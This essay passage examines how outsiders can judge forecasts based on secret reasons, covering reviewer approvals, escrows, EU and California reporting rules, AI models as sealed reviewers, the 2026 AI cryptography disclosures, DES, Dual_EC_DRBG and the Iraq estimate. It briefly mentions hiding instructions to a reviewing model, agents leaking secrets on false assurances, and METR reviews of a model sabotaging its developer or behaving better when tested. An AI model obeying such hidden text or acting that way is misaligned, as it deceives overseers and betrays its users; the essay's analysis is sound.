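Any careful reader can confirm that the reasoning exists. This rules out an empty file, but a long and confused argument would pass too.

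Only an expert can judge whether the reasoning is sound. The expert has to check the trials and the inference from them. Ideally, the expert also knows whether anyone has tried the same training method before.

Even a sound argument may not support 80%. The trials might show that the method works in unfamiliar kitchens but give little evidence about whether anybody will build a reliable robot by June 2028. Reviewers who are good at forecasting can test this by writing down their own probabilities after reading the argument. If her figure is still sealed, they should do this before they see it, because it may influence theirs. If they write 45%, 50% and 60%, her figure is probably too high, however much they admire the method.

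Whether she is right to withhold the method depends on who could misuse it and how much of it is already in print, so judging this may require a security expert instead of a roboticist. The answer is independent of the others, since a sound method may be harmless and an unsound argument may mention a real weakness in a computer network. But the secrecy experiments suggest that audiences can easily mistake "this is dangerous" for "this is correct". The reviewers should therefore publish four separate answers, with "we could not tell" as an option for each.

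### How much an approval is worth

After hearing the researcher's claim to have a secret reason, her audience gave it a 25% chance of being good. Suppose a reviewer approves sound reasoning 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one approval raises the chance that her reasoning is sound to

(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.60.

On the same assumptions, the audience's forecast that the robot will pass its test rises from 42.5% to 60%. A rejection would lower the chance that her reasoning is sound to 4% and the forecast to 32%.

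A second independent approval raises the 60% to 87%, and a third raises it to 97%. "Independent" here means that if the reasoning has a flaw, the second reviewer is no more likely to miss it because the first one did. Two reviewers who trained in the same laboratory and trust the same robot simulator may miss the same flaws. If the second reviewer always reaches the same verdict as the first, the figure stays at 60%. If the second follows the first half the time and judges independently otherwise, the figure rises to 70%. So the organisation should choose reviewers from different backgrounds and have them write down their verdicts before they talk to each other.

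The 90% and 20% are invented. An organiser could estimate the real rates by giving the same reviewers old arguments that experts now know to be good or bad. If the reviewers approved four of 20 bad arguments, the best estimate would be 20%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 6% to 44%. The audience would still learn more from this rough estimate than from a list of the reviewers' qualifications.

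### How many people should read the secret

Every additional reader might leak it. If ten people read the file and each has a 2% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup> ≈ 18%.

With three readers, the risk of a leak is about 6%. On these numbers, the third independent approval raises confidence in the reasoning by ten percentage points and the risk of a leak by about two. A fifth approval adds less than one point of confidence but nearly as much risk as the third, so two or three well-chosen readers are usually enough. Even one reader may be too many if a leak could kill many people.

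The best reviewers are probably the most likely to use what they learn. A roboticist who understands the training method well enough to judge it can also use it, and may do so years later without remembering where the idea came from. A retired expert has less opportunity to use it but may not know the latest work.

The organisers can limit the damage from a leak by dividing the file between reviewers. One reviewer could check the trial statistics without learning how the researcher trained the robot, while another studies the method. But then both may miss a flaw, for example if the trials tested an earlier version of the method than the one the researcher describes.

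### Ways to rig a review

The researcher could pick a friend as her reviewer, or pay someone who hopes for more work from her. If a friendly reviewer approves unsound reasoning 70% of the time instead of 20%, an approval raises the audience's confidence that the reasoning is sound from 25% to only 30%. To prevent this, the organising body can choose reviewers at random from a list of qualified people, and she can pay that body a fixed sum in advance. In a small field, the list may have only five people, all of whom know her, so the reviewers should also publish their connections to her.

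She could also ask a narrow question. Reviewers asked only whether the argument contains a mathematical error may honestly answer "no" even if the trials behind it are worthless. Somebody else should therefore write the questions, and the reviewers should be free to add anything important that the questions left out.

A more serious trick is to commission several reviews and publish only a favorable one, which is another form of selective revealing. If she secretly hires four reviewers, the chance that at least one approves unsound reasoning is 1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 59%, so an audience that knew this should raise its 25% only to 36%, not 60%. The remedy is to register each review publicly, with the hash of the file, before it begins. The audience should count any registered review without a published result as a rejection and ignore unregistered reviews.

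Finally, she could show the reviewers only her best trials. The EU code partly addresses a similar problem by requiring companies to give the regulator at least five random examples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more on request. Her reviewers could likewise choose trial records at random. If she had falsified a fifth of the records, a random sample of five would contain no false ones about 33% of the time, but a sample of twenty would contain none only about 1% of the time.

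Random checks can't find trials she never recorded. To make omissions harder, she could publish a hash of her laboratory log every week, before she knows which trials she will want to hide. The reviewers could also run a few new trials themselves, or interview her colleagues without her. A colleague who tells them about missing trials may risk losing their job. SB 53 protects certain safety staff at AI companies who report serious dangers to the authorities or to people inside the company with power over the matter, but it doesn't protect them if they tell a private reviewer.

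### Escrows that open when claims match

Some forecasters might share a secret reason if they knew others had already thought of it. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) propose an intermediary for situations like this, an escrow agent who holds sensitive information and forwards it only under conditions set in advance. For example, a victim of sexual harassment could deposit a complaint that goes to the authorities only if the agent receives another allegation against the same person, so nobody has to be the first to speak. They also discuss using escrows for whistleblowing.

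Since 2015, the American non-profit Callisto has offered college students an escrow that matches allegations. There is no sign that anyone has used an escrow for AI forecasts, but researchers could deposit their secret reasons for expecting a capability, and the agent would act when three people in unconnected laboratories had deposited the same reason. Without publishing the reason, the agent could announce that three people had reached it independently. This would be much better evidence than three separate claims to have secrets, which might all be different. The agent could also tell the three depositors that others had reached the same reason, so keeping quiet may achieve little.

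Matching ideas would be harder than matching allegations, which name a person. Two researchers may describe the same training method in different words, so their hashes wouldn't match and an expert would have to read every deposit. That expert would end up with a collection of the field's most dangerous ideas, which would be an obvious target for thieves.

Depositors could also cheat. A company could submit 200 guesses to learn which matched other people's secrets, and a forecaster could ask two friends to deposit her idea. The agent can discourage guessing by verifying identities and limiting each person to a few deposits. Friends are harder to catch, though the agent can ask each depositor for dated notes showing how the idea developed.

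### Government offices that receive forecasts

Governments can require companies to show their forecasts to officials, rather than invite companies to find a reviewer. The EU code comes closest to requiring capability forecasts with their reasoning. A company that signs it must define levels of danger for risks such as help with biological weapons, and estimate when it will have a model above the highest level it has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must justify it and state its assumptions and uncertainties. METR (2025) published a sample document for companies with a section for these estimates.

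The company must send the whole document to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, within five business days of giving it final approval. Separate reports on individual models must describe important changes in the risks, such as new ways of improving capabilities or much more efficient designs. Forecasters are most likely to call these ideas too dangerous to publish. The public gets a summary at most, and companies can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards from it.

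Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the AI Office could enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August. The office sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But the code sets duties for companies, not for the office, and the office does not seem to have published a verdict on anyone's estimates.

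It may also lack the people to reach one. In July 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wrote that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following the frontier of AI development. They recommended a foresight unit and a safety unit of 100 people in their statement, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*. Without such staff, officials could have a good forecast without recognising it. They could at least score the companies' estimates as the dates pass and publish the totals, as Mandel and Barnes did for intelligence forecasts.

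California's SB 53 covers risk assessments, which may or may not include forecasts. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. "Catastrophic" means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to a California Assembly analysis. The law instead exempts the summaries from public-records requests, and only officials with a specific need to know may see them.

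Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the portal the office has opened for the summaries but doesn't give the number received. A company writes its own summary, so officials may never see the full assessment. The law requires them to review reports of serious incidents but not the summaries, and the annual public report that begins in 2027 will cover only incidents. A company that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can be fined up to $1 million, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. That maximum is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company large enough to fall under this part of the law.

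Both systems therefore do more to warn a government than to persuade the public. That may be enough when only the government has to act. A ministry can decide whether to stockpile vaccines without voters having read the forecast, though it may need them to accept the cost.

### AI models that read the secret and are erased

A computer can delete the researcher's method after reviewing it, which a human reviewer can't do. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an AI model as the trusted intermediary. The parties agree on the model, its instructions, and its permitted inputs and outputs. In one example, a regulator suspects that a company stores private data unsafely. The model inspects the company's code and databases and can answer only "YES" or "NO".

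The researcher could use the same design to ask whether her reasoning supports a probability of at least 60%. A one-word answer reveals almost nothing about her method. But the organisers must limit the number of questions, because 20 yes-or-no answers can single out one possibility among a million.

For this to work, the model must keep nothing after the session, and information must leave only by the agreed route. Users must be able to verify that the right model ran with the right instructions, and the model must be good at the task. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that all of this is currently "only partially achievable". Their proposal could run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The hardware can issue a signed statement, called an attestation, identifying the program that is running.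 But attackers can sometimes infer what happens inside from its timing or power use, and the Nvidia AI chips that Shumailov and colleagues discuss did not keep data in memory confidential.

They also ran a small test of competence, asking Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, to check whether networks were coloured with three colours so that no two connected points shared one. It recognised only 14% of the correct colourings. When it approved a colouring, it was right 83% of the time. But its overall accuracy of 35% implies that about 73% of the colourings were correct to begin with, so its approval made a colouring only ten percentage points more likely to be correct. Current models would do far better on this puzzle, but that wouldn't show they can judge an argument about robots in 2028.

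Users can fully verify which model is running only if it is public, but then the researcher can practise on her own copy, rewriting her argument until it passes. She could also hide instructions to the model in her text. One remedy is to have her seal the text before the organisers choose one of several models at random, and to allow no second attempt.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to sell secrets using similar hardware. An inventor who describes an idea to an investor risks having it stolen, but the investor won't pay without hearing it. In this design, each side sends an AI agent into the sealed environment, where the inventor's agent can explain the idea in full. If the agents agree on a price, the investor pays and receives the idea. If not, the program deletes the session. A forecaster could adapt the design so that only a verdict leaves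 the environment.

Because secure hardware sometimes fails, Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several providers, so that *k* of them would have to conspire to read it. If each has a probability *p* of being caught and would then pay a penalty *C*, the arrangement deters theft of secrets worth up to

*kC*(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>) / (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If the chance of being caught is 30% and the penalty is $10 million, one provider can protect a secret worth about $4.3 million, and five providers can protect a secret worth about $250 million. The formula assumes that thieves want money and fear fines, so it provides little assurance if the secret would help build a weapon and the thief is a hostile government.

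The paper presents an economic model, and early experiments with the idea have been disappointing. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) reports that AI players in the board game Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate under NDAI rules. Bottazzi and Park suspected that the agents didn't recognise when they were safe. They had ten language models play an inventor's agent in 2,000 runs and scored how much each reply revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. None of the runs used real secure hardware.

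| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| They were not secure | 0.30 |
| They were secure, with no way to check | 0.45 |
| They were secure, and a check passed | 0.47 |
| They were secure, but a check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less when the check failed than when they had only an unverified assurance. When the check succeeded, seven models revealed more and three revealed less, including GPT-4o, whose disclosure fell by 71%. An unverified assurance led the models to reveal 50% more than they did without one, so a thief could get secrets out of them by claiming to be secure.

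Nobody appears to have used either design to judge an AI forecast. The researcher could avoid the problem with timid or gullible agents by entering her file herself and letting a single model read it, as Shumailov and colleagues propose. She would still have to check the attestation first, and her audience would have to decide whether to trust the model's opinion of her argument.

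## How confidential review has worked in practice

In one week of late 2026, the public had to judge two sets of AI discoveries about encryption that only a few people had read. Outside cryptographers reviewed the first set before Anthropic published it. The second set is still secret, so the public must rely on what government agencies and AI companies say about it. Every bank and software maker needs a forecast of how long today's encryption will last, and the discoveries bear on that forecast, though they were not forecasts themselves.

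### Rumours about RSA and the review of the lattice papers

Besides elliptic curves, websites and banks use RSA, an older system that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A large quantum computer could break both, so the US standards agency, NIST, has published post-quantum standards meant to resist such a machine. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

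*AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes rumours that AI had broken encryption, including false claims about RSA, which spread through the second half of November. A real secret may have started some of them. On 16 November, Anthropic had given several cryptographers a set of results about lattices that an unreleased version of its Claude model had found. Researchers discussed the results that month at a closed-door meeting at MIT, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Confusion, Government Warnings* (Newsroom America, 2026). The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi then posted that he had seen a "very significant" result that did not concern RSA. His post was correct, but it also confirmed that there was a secret.

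At the end of the month Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, shared the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group. It listed 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, all serving in a personal capacity. Otto (2026) noted in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the site did not explain how the group would choose cases or publish its findings. Weis soon clarified that the group was independent of Anthropic and that he had not meant to hint at anything. By then, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation*, his post had fed the rumours. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of the group who had hosted the MIT meeting, wrote on 29 November that some of the rumours were exaggerated and others "flat out wrong".

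The next day Anthropic published four papers, and the group published its verdict in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Three of the papers supported the security of some lattice systems. The fourth described a quantum attack on lattices built from several components of size *n*. For a fixed number of components, its running time grows like

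*n*<sup>O(log *n*)</sup>,

which is far slower than the exponential growth of earlier attacks. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA become stronger by adding components and keep *n* at 256. At their lowest security levels, the group put the cost of the new attack at far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, so it is much worse than attacks that cryptographers already knew and considered hopeless. The group advised everyone to continue moving to the new standards.

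Some members had already held the results for two weeks, and they asked people to believe only that the attack did not currently threaten the standards. Readers didn't have to rely on their word for long, because anyone could redo the estimate from the papers.

One part of the assessment did depend on trusting Anthropic, which reported that it had found no better attacks using ordinary computers, and none at all on lattices with less structure. The group attributed this claim to Anthropic and counted it as evidence that the less structured systems are secure, but Martin's news report presented it as the group's own finding. A failed search is good evidence only if people know how thorough it was, and the group asked AI laboratories to share what they had tried and how much effort they had spent.

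The group also thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future. This was its closest statement to a capability forecast, but it can't be scored because the group gave no date or probability.

### A warning about discoveries that nobody would describe

On 2 December, just after the rumours subsided, the NSA, which protects US government communications and intercepts foreign ones, issued a joint statement with two other federal cybersecurity offices. They wrote that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". In consultation with the companies, they assessed that these discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

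On the same day, the NSA, on its own, told owners of classified systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It called the discoveries and quantum computing together "a significant threat", Alspach (2026) reported in *Why AI Could Threaten Encryption Before Quantum Computing*. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026).

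The agencies' positions may be compatible, though the agencies did not explain how. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, points out in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more. It worries that adversaries will record messages today and decrypt them decades later. A weakness could therefore be serious for the NSA but harmless to someone ordering shoes.

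The NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms, as Sabin (2026) observed in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. At first, readers could not tell whether the NSA meant Anthropic's lattice papers. The evidence suggested it meant something else, since the NSA referred to several companies and left its advice on the lattice standards unchanged, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*.

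A few hours later, eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly supported the government's advice and endorsed the switch to post-quantum standards. Many of them had already begun switching, so their signatures were weak evidence about the secret discoveries. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, one of the signatories, wrote that it had been "briefed on something" and that this was a big deal, but that he could not give all the details yet, as TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) reports.

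On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results Anthropic had reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. As Soghoian (2026) pointed out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, this appears to refer to the published lattice papers. NIST gave no verdict on the private discoveries, though a hurried reader could easily have thought it had.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, went further, telling the *Financial Times* that there had been a new and valid discovery and that it posed no immediate threat. But the centre had learned of the discovery from an NSA briefing, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). Unless its own mathematicians had checked the work, the centre was repeating the NSA's verdict, not providing a second review.

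The companies confirmed their part in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) posted on 5 December. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some encryption in use. The findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and they would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

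Two of the details the companies gave are useful evidence. If two laboratories independently found the same weakness, it is probably real and others will probably find it too, although the companies did not say that it was the same one. They also announced that they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Moving sooner costs money, so the decision suggests more concern than the words "no immediate threat" do. However, the companies might also pay to reassure nervous customers even if the danger were small.

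The statement contained no hash of the findings. With a proper nonce, a hash would have revealed nothing, and it would have let outsiders confirm later what the companies knew on 5 December. The companies also offered nothing like the zero-knowledge proofs Google had published for its secret quantum circuits. If their attacks already work on small keys, they could have solved a public puzzle, such as the elliptic-curve puzzles the company Certicom set in 1997. A solution would have proved that an attack existed without showing how it worked, though it would also have revealed which system was weak.

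By 7 December the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on cryptography research that uses AI, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The rules might require researchers to hold security clearances and show the NSA their findings first. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work. If the rules take effect, an independent group like the one that assessed the lattice papers might see future results only with the NSA's permission.

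### Guesses, headlines and prices

Experts tried to infer the undisclosed discovery from the NSA's advice. The agency had told operators to find and remove several cryptographic methods, some of them common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, but accepted RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits as a stopgap. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, inferred that the discovery might be an attack that ordinary computers could run on popular 256-bit elliptic curves. Bellovin reached a similar view and thought AI had probably made no progress on factoring. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported that a reliable source had told him one of those curves, P-256, was broken in cryptographers' loose sense of the word.

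These inferences may be correct, but the guidance is weak evidence for them. As Matishak and Martin note, none of the methods the NSA told operators to remove is currently approved for national security systems. The NSA might therefore have listed them even if the experts were wrong. If the experts were right, though, the NSA revealed much of what it was trying to hide, because useful advice has to tell people what to replace, which also shows attackers where to look.

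People who claimed inside knowledge disagreed in public. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) reports that Prince first advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected, then retreated to telling them to follow the NSA's guidelines. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings and called the matter a strategic priority, not an emergency. Soghoian understood that those who had learned the details were sworn to secrecy and risked losing access to the biggest event in their field if they talked, which gave the people best able to correct a mistake a strong reason to keep quiet.

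The headlines went further than the agencies' statements. Tangermann's (2026) *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* attributed to the NSA a claim it had not made. Bitcoin, whose signatures rely on elliptic curves, fell from about $59,600 on 1 December to about $43,200 on the 5th. The companies' joint statement raised its price by about $1,400 within three minutes, but it lost that gain by mid-afternoon. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that shares in cybersecurity companies soared. A US official told them that bank accounts were not being drained and that people did not need to hoard food.

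Others reacted more calmly. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but thought businesses should move quickly to new algorithms anyway. The digital-rights group EFF called the news a big deal but not the end of the world in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026), and told ordinary users to keep their software up to date.

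This advice required little trust, because governments had already planned the same change because of quantum computers. The secret affected only how quickly to make it. In an invented example, a firm plans to finish in 2030 but could finish in 2027 for an extra $1 million, and a break between those dates would cost it $50 million. The firm should hurry if it thinks the chance of such a break is above 2%, and it could reach that estimate even if it doubted the NSA. But Soghoian warned that a rushed change can take important systems down. If that raised the cost of hurrying to $10 million, the firm would need to put the chance above 20%, which is a lot to accept on an unexplained assurance.

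### Reviewers inside AI laboratories

Reviews of AI companies' own risk reports have been quieter and more orderly. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would secretly sabotage the company or its users, and METR published a review alongside it. Anthropic had removed some passages from the public version, but METR's reviewers could read them. The reviewers agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though they disagreed with parts of Anthropic's argument.

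In 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and reached the same overall verdict. METR's main criticism was that the model might recognise when it was being tested and behave better, which would make its good results less reassuring. Criticism like this is more useful to outsiders than bare approval because it shows them the weakest step in an argument they can only partly read.

In August 2025, before OpenAI released models that anyone could download and modify, it asked outside reviewers, including METR, to criticise its method for estimating how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the models. It then listed which of their recommendations it had adopted and which it had declined, so readers could judge some of the disagreements for themselves.

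In October 2026 Anthropic greatly expanded METR's access. Six METR employees now have access similar to that of Anthropic's staff, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

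OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The agreed scope is the main weakness of these terms, because an assessor who is free to publish may still never receive the files that matter most. This is less of a problem at Anthropic, where METR has broader access, because it is harder to hide a failed trial from people who can read a company's internal messages.

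The comparison with bank examiners also suggests a risk in long access. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to investigate its supervision of banks. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks they worked in and were reluctant to speak up. Long access helps reviewers learn where to look, but it also gives them colleagues they may not want to embarrass. METR now works inside both companies, so anyone who relied on it for two opinions would be getting both from one organisation.

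None of these reviews appears to have covered a capability forecast with a date and a probability. They mainly assessed how much risk an existing model posed. Those assessments are also hard to score, because a year without sabotage is likely whether the risk was 0.1% or 2%, and nobody can yet say how often such reviewers are right.

### The secret design of DES

In a few older cases, people eventually learned whether the hidden reasons were good. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for unclassified data that IBM had designed with advice from the NSA. The full algorithm was public, but IBM and the NSA kept secret the reasons behind its S-boxes, eight tables that scramble the data. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

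The US Senate's intelligence committee investigated the Data Encryption Standard in confidence and published a short summary in 1978. It concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design, though the agency had helped indirectly with the S-boxes and had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough. The public could not check these findings at the time.

In the 1990s, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis, which studies how small changes to a message alter its encrypted form. It worked very well against several other ciphers but surprisingly badly against DES, and even slight changes to the S-boxes made DES much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that his team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. After talking to the NSA, they kept their reasons secret because publishing them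 would have shown everyone how to attack other ciphers.

So the secret reasons were sound, and publishing them would have been dangerous. The secret lasted about 16 years, compared with two months for Google's circuits, but very few people outside governments studied ciphers in the 1970s. The designers' knowledge also had limits. Their tables gave no special protection against another attack, linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993.

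The critics were right in their second objection, that the key was too short. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are about 72 quadrillion (2<sup>56</sup>) possible keys. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. In 1998 the EFF built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. According to a history the NSA later declassified, the agency had wanted 48 bits, IBM had wanted 64, and they compromised on 56. With 64 bits, the same search would have taken 256 times as long, or about 20 months.

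Outsiders were wrong about the part of the DES design whose reasons they couldn't read, and right about the part they could check with arithmetic alone. The Senate committee was also right that nobody had tampered with DES, but that did not mean DES was strong enough.

### A trapdoor in a random number generator

The 1994 disclosure about DES gave people good reason to trust the NSA's next secret design. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers that encryption needs. The NSA had largely designed the method. It uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and the standard did not show how *Q* was chosen.

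The generator keeps a secret number *r*. It outputs most of one coordinate of the point *rQ*, and calculates its next secret number from the point *rP*. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*. Then

*e* × (*rQ*) = *rP*.

Someone who knows *e* can therefore work out the next secret number from the public output and predict everything the generator will produce. The output omits only 16 bits of the coordinate, so they have just 65,536 possibilities to try. Anyone else would first have to find *e*, which is as hard as breaking the curve.

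Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in August 2007, 14 months after publication. They did not accuse anyone, since the equation shows only that a trapdoor was possible. Deriving *Q* from a public text with a hash function would have been an easy remedy, because nobody could then have known *e*. In 2004 John Kelsey of NIST had asked where *Q* came from. One of the standard's editors replied that the NSA had rejected this method and had not allowed him to discuss the matter publicly.

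NIST kept the method in its standard for years after the warning. In 2013, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, newspapers reported that the NSA had deliberately put a weakness into a standard that matched this one. NIST then told people to stop using the generator, and withdrew it the next year. Reuters reported that RSA Security had received $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default in one of its products. The company denied knowingly weakening anything. Nobody has published *e*, so the trapdoor's existence remains an inference, but few cryptographers doubt it.

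NIST was supposed to be the trusted intermediary here, but a panel of outside experts concluded in 2014 that it had relied too much on the NSA. NIST had asked the right question but accepted a refusal to answer, so people who trusted NIST were in effect trusting the NSA.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

The closest parallel to a hidden capability forecast is the US intelligence estimate of October 2002 on Iraq. Agencies wrote it in about three weeks, as Congress was deciding whether to authorise a war. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They forecast that Iraq, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon before the end of the decade.

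The Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the invasion and reported in 2004 that there were no stockpiles and that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. A Senate committee found that most of the estimate's main judgements were overstated or went beyond the underlying intelligence. The factual basis for the forecast of a nuclear weapon was wrong, but the forecast itself could not be fairly tested because the war had removed the government.

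The judgements looked better confirmed than they were, because much of the agreement among the several agencies that endorsed them came from shared sources. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories, for example, rested mainly on one informant, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence controlled and American intelligence officers had not questioned directly.

The classified text did record serious disagreement. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and, seeing no good evidence of a weapon, would not estimate when Iraq might have one. Energy Department experts, who knew the most about uranium centrifuges, doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for centrifuges. Three days after the estimate, the government released a public version. It stated as fact many claims that had begun with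 "we judge" and did not reveal which agencies disagreed. Members of Congress could read the full text, but only a handful reportedly did.

United Nations inspectors also provided an independent check after they returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003, 13 days before the invasion began, the head of the UN's nuclear agency told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges.

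### Features that went with reliable verdicts

The verdicts that held up concerned something outsiders could test. Cryptographers attacked DES for 15 years without knowing why its tables were designed as they were, and anyone could read the lattice papers on the day of the group's assessment. Two outsiders could find the problem in Dual_EC_DRBG within 14 months because it had been published, although publication did not prevent the failure. Outsiders could not test the verdict on the Iraqi programme until the inspectors returned. A forecaster who publishes resolution criteria and intermediate predictions gives outsiders something similar to test, even if her method stays secret.

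A reviewer's interests predicted its behaviour better than its record did. The NSA was honest about the S-boxes and apparently dishonest about *Q*, and both choices suited an agency that wanted to keep others out of a system while keeping its own access. A short DES key favoured whoever could afford the largest machine, and the trapdoor in *Q* worked only for someone who knew *e*. By the same reasoning, the NSA's 2026 warning is more credible than a reassurance from it would be, because stronger encryption makes its own spying harder. The accompanying claim that there was no immediate threat is less credible than the warning, because every organisation that made it wanted to avoid a panic.

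Narrow and explicit questions also helped. The cryptographers in 2026 stated which standards they had considered, at which sizes, and what they had taken from Anthropic. METR published its disagreements along with its verdict. The dissents in 2002 were largely correct, but the public version concealed who held them and how strongly. An audience should therefore ask for the reviewers' votes and the minority's reasons, as well as the majority's conclusion.

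These patterns come from very few cases. The truth is known for three of the older verdicts, and one of them, on the S-boxes, was right. Even if those three were a random sample, the true success rate of such reviews could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. They aren't a random sample, because people remember secret assurances that led to a scandal or a surprising vindication and forget the ones that were quietly correct. The features of these reviews also occurred together, so nobody can tell whether the Iraq estimate failed because its sources overlapped, because it was rushed, or because outsiders couldn't test it. The Iraq estimate is also the only one of these cases that included a dated capability forecast.
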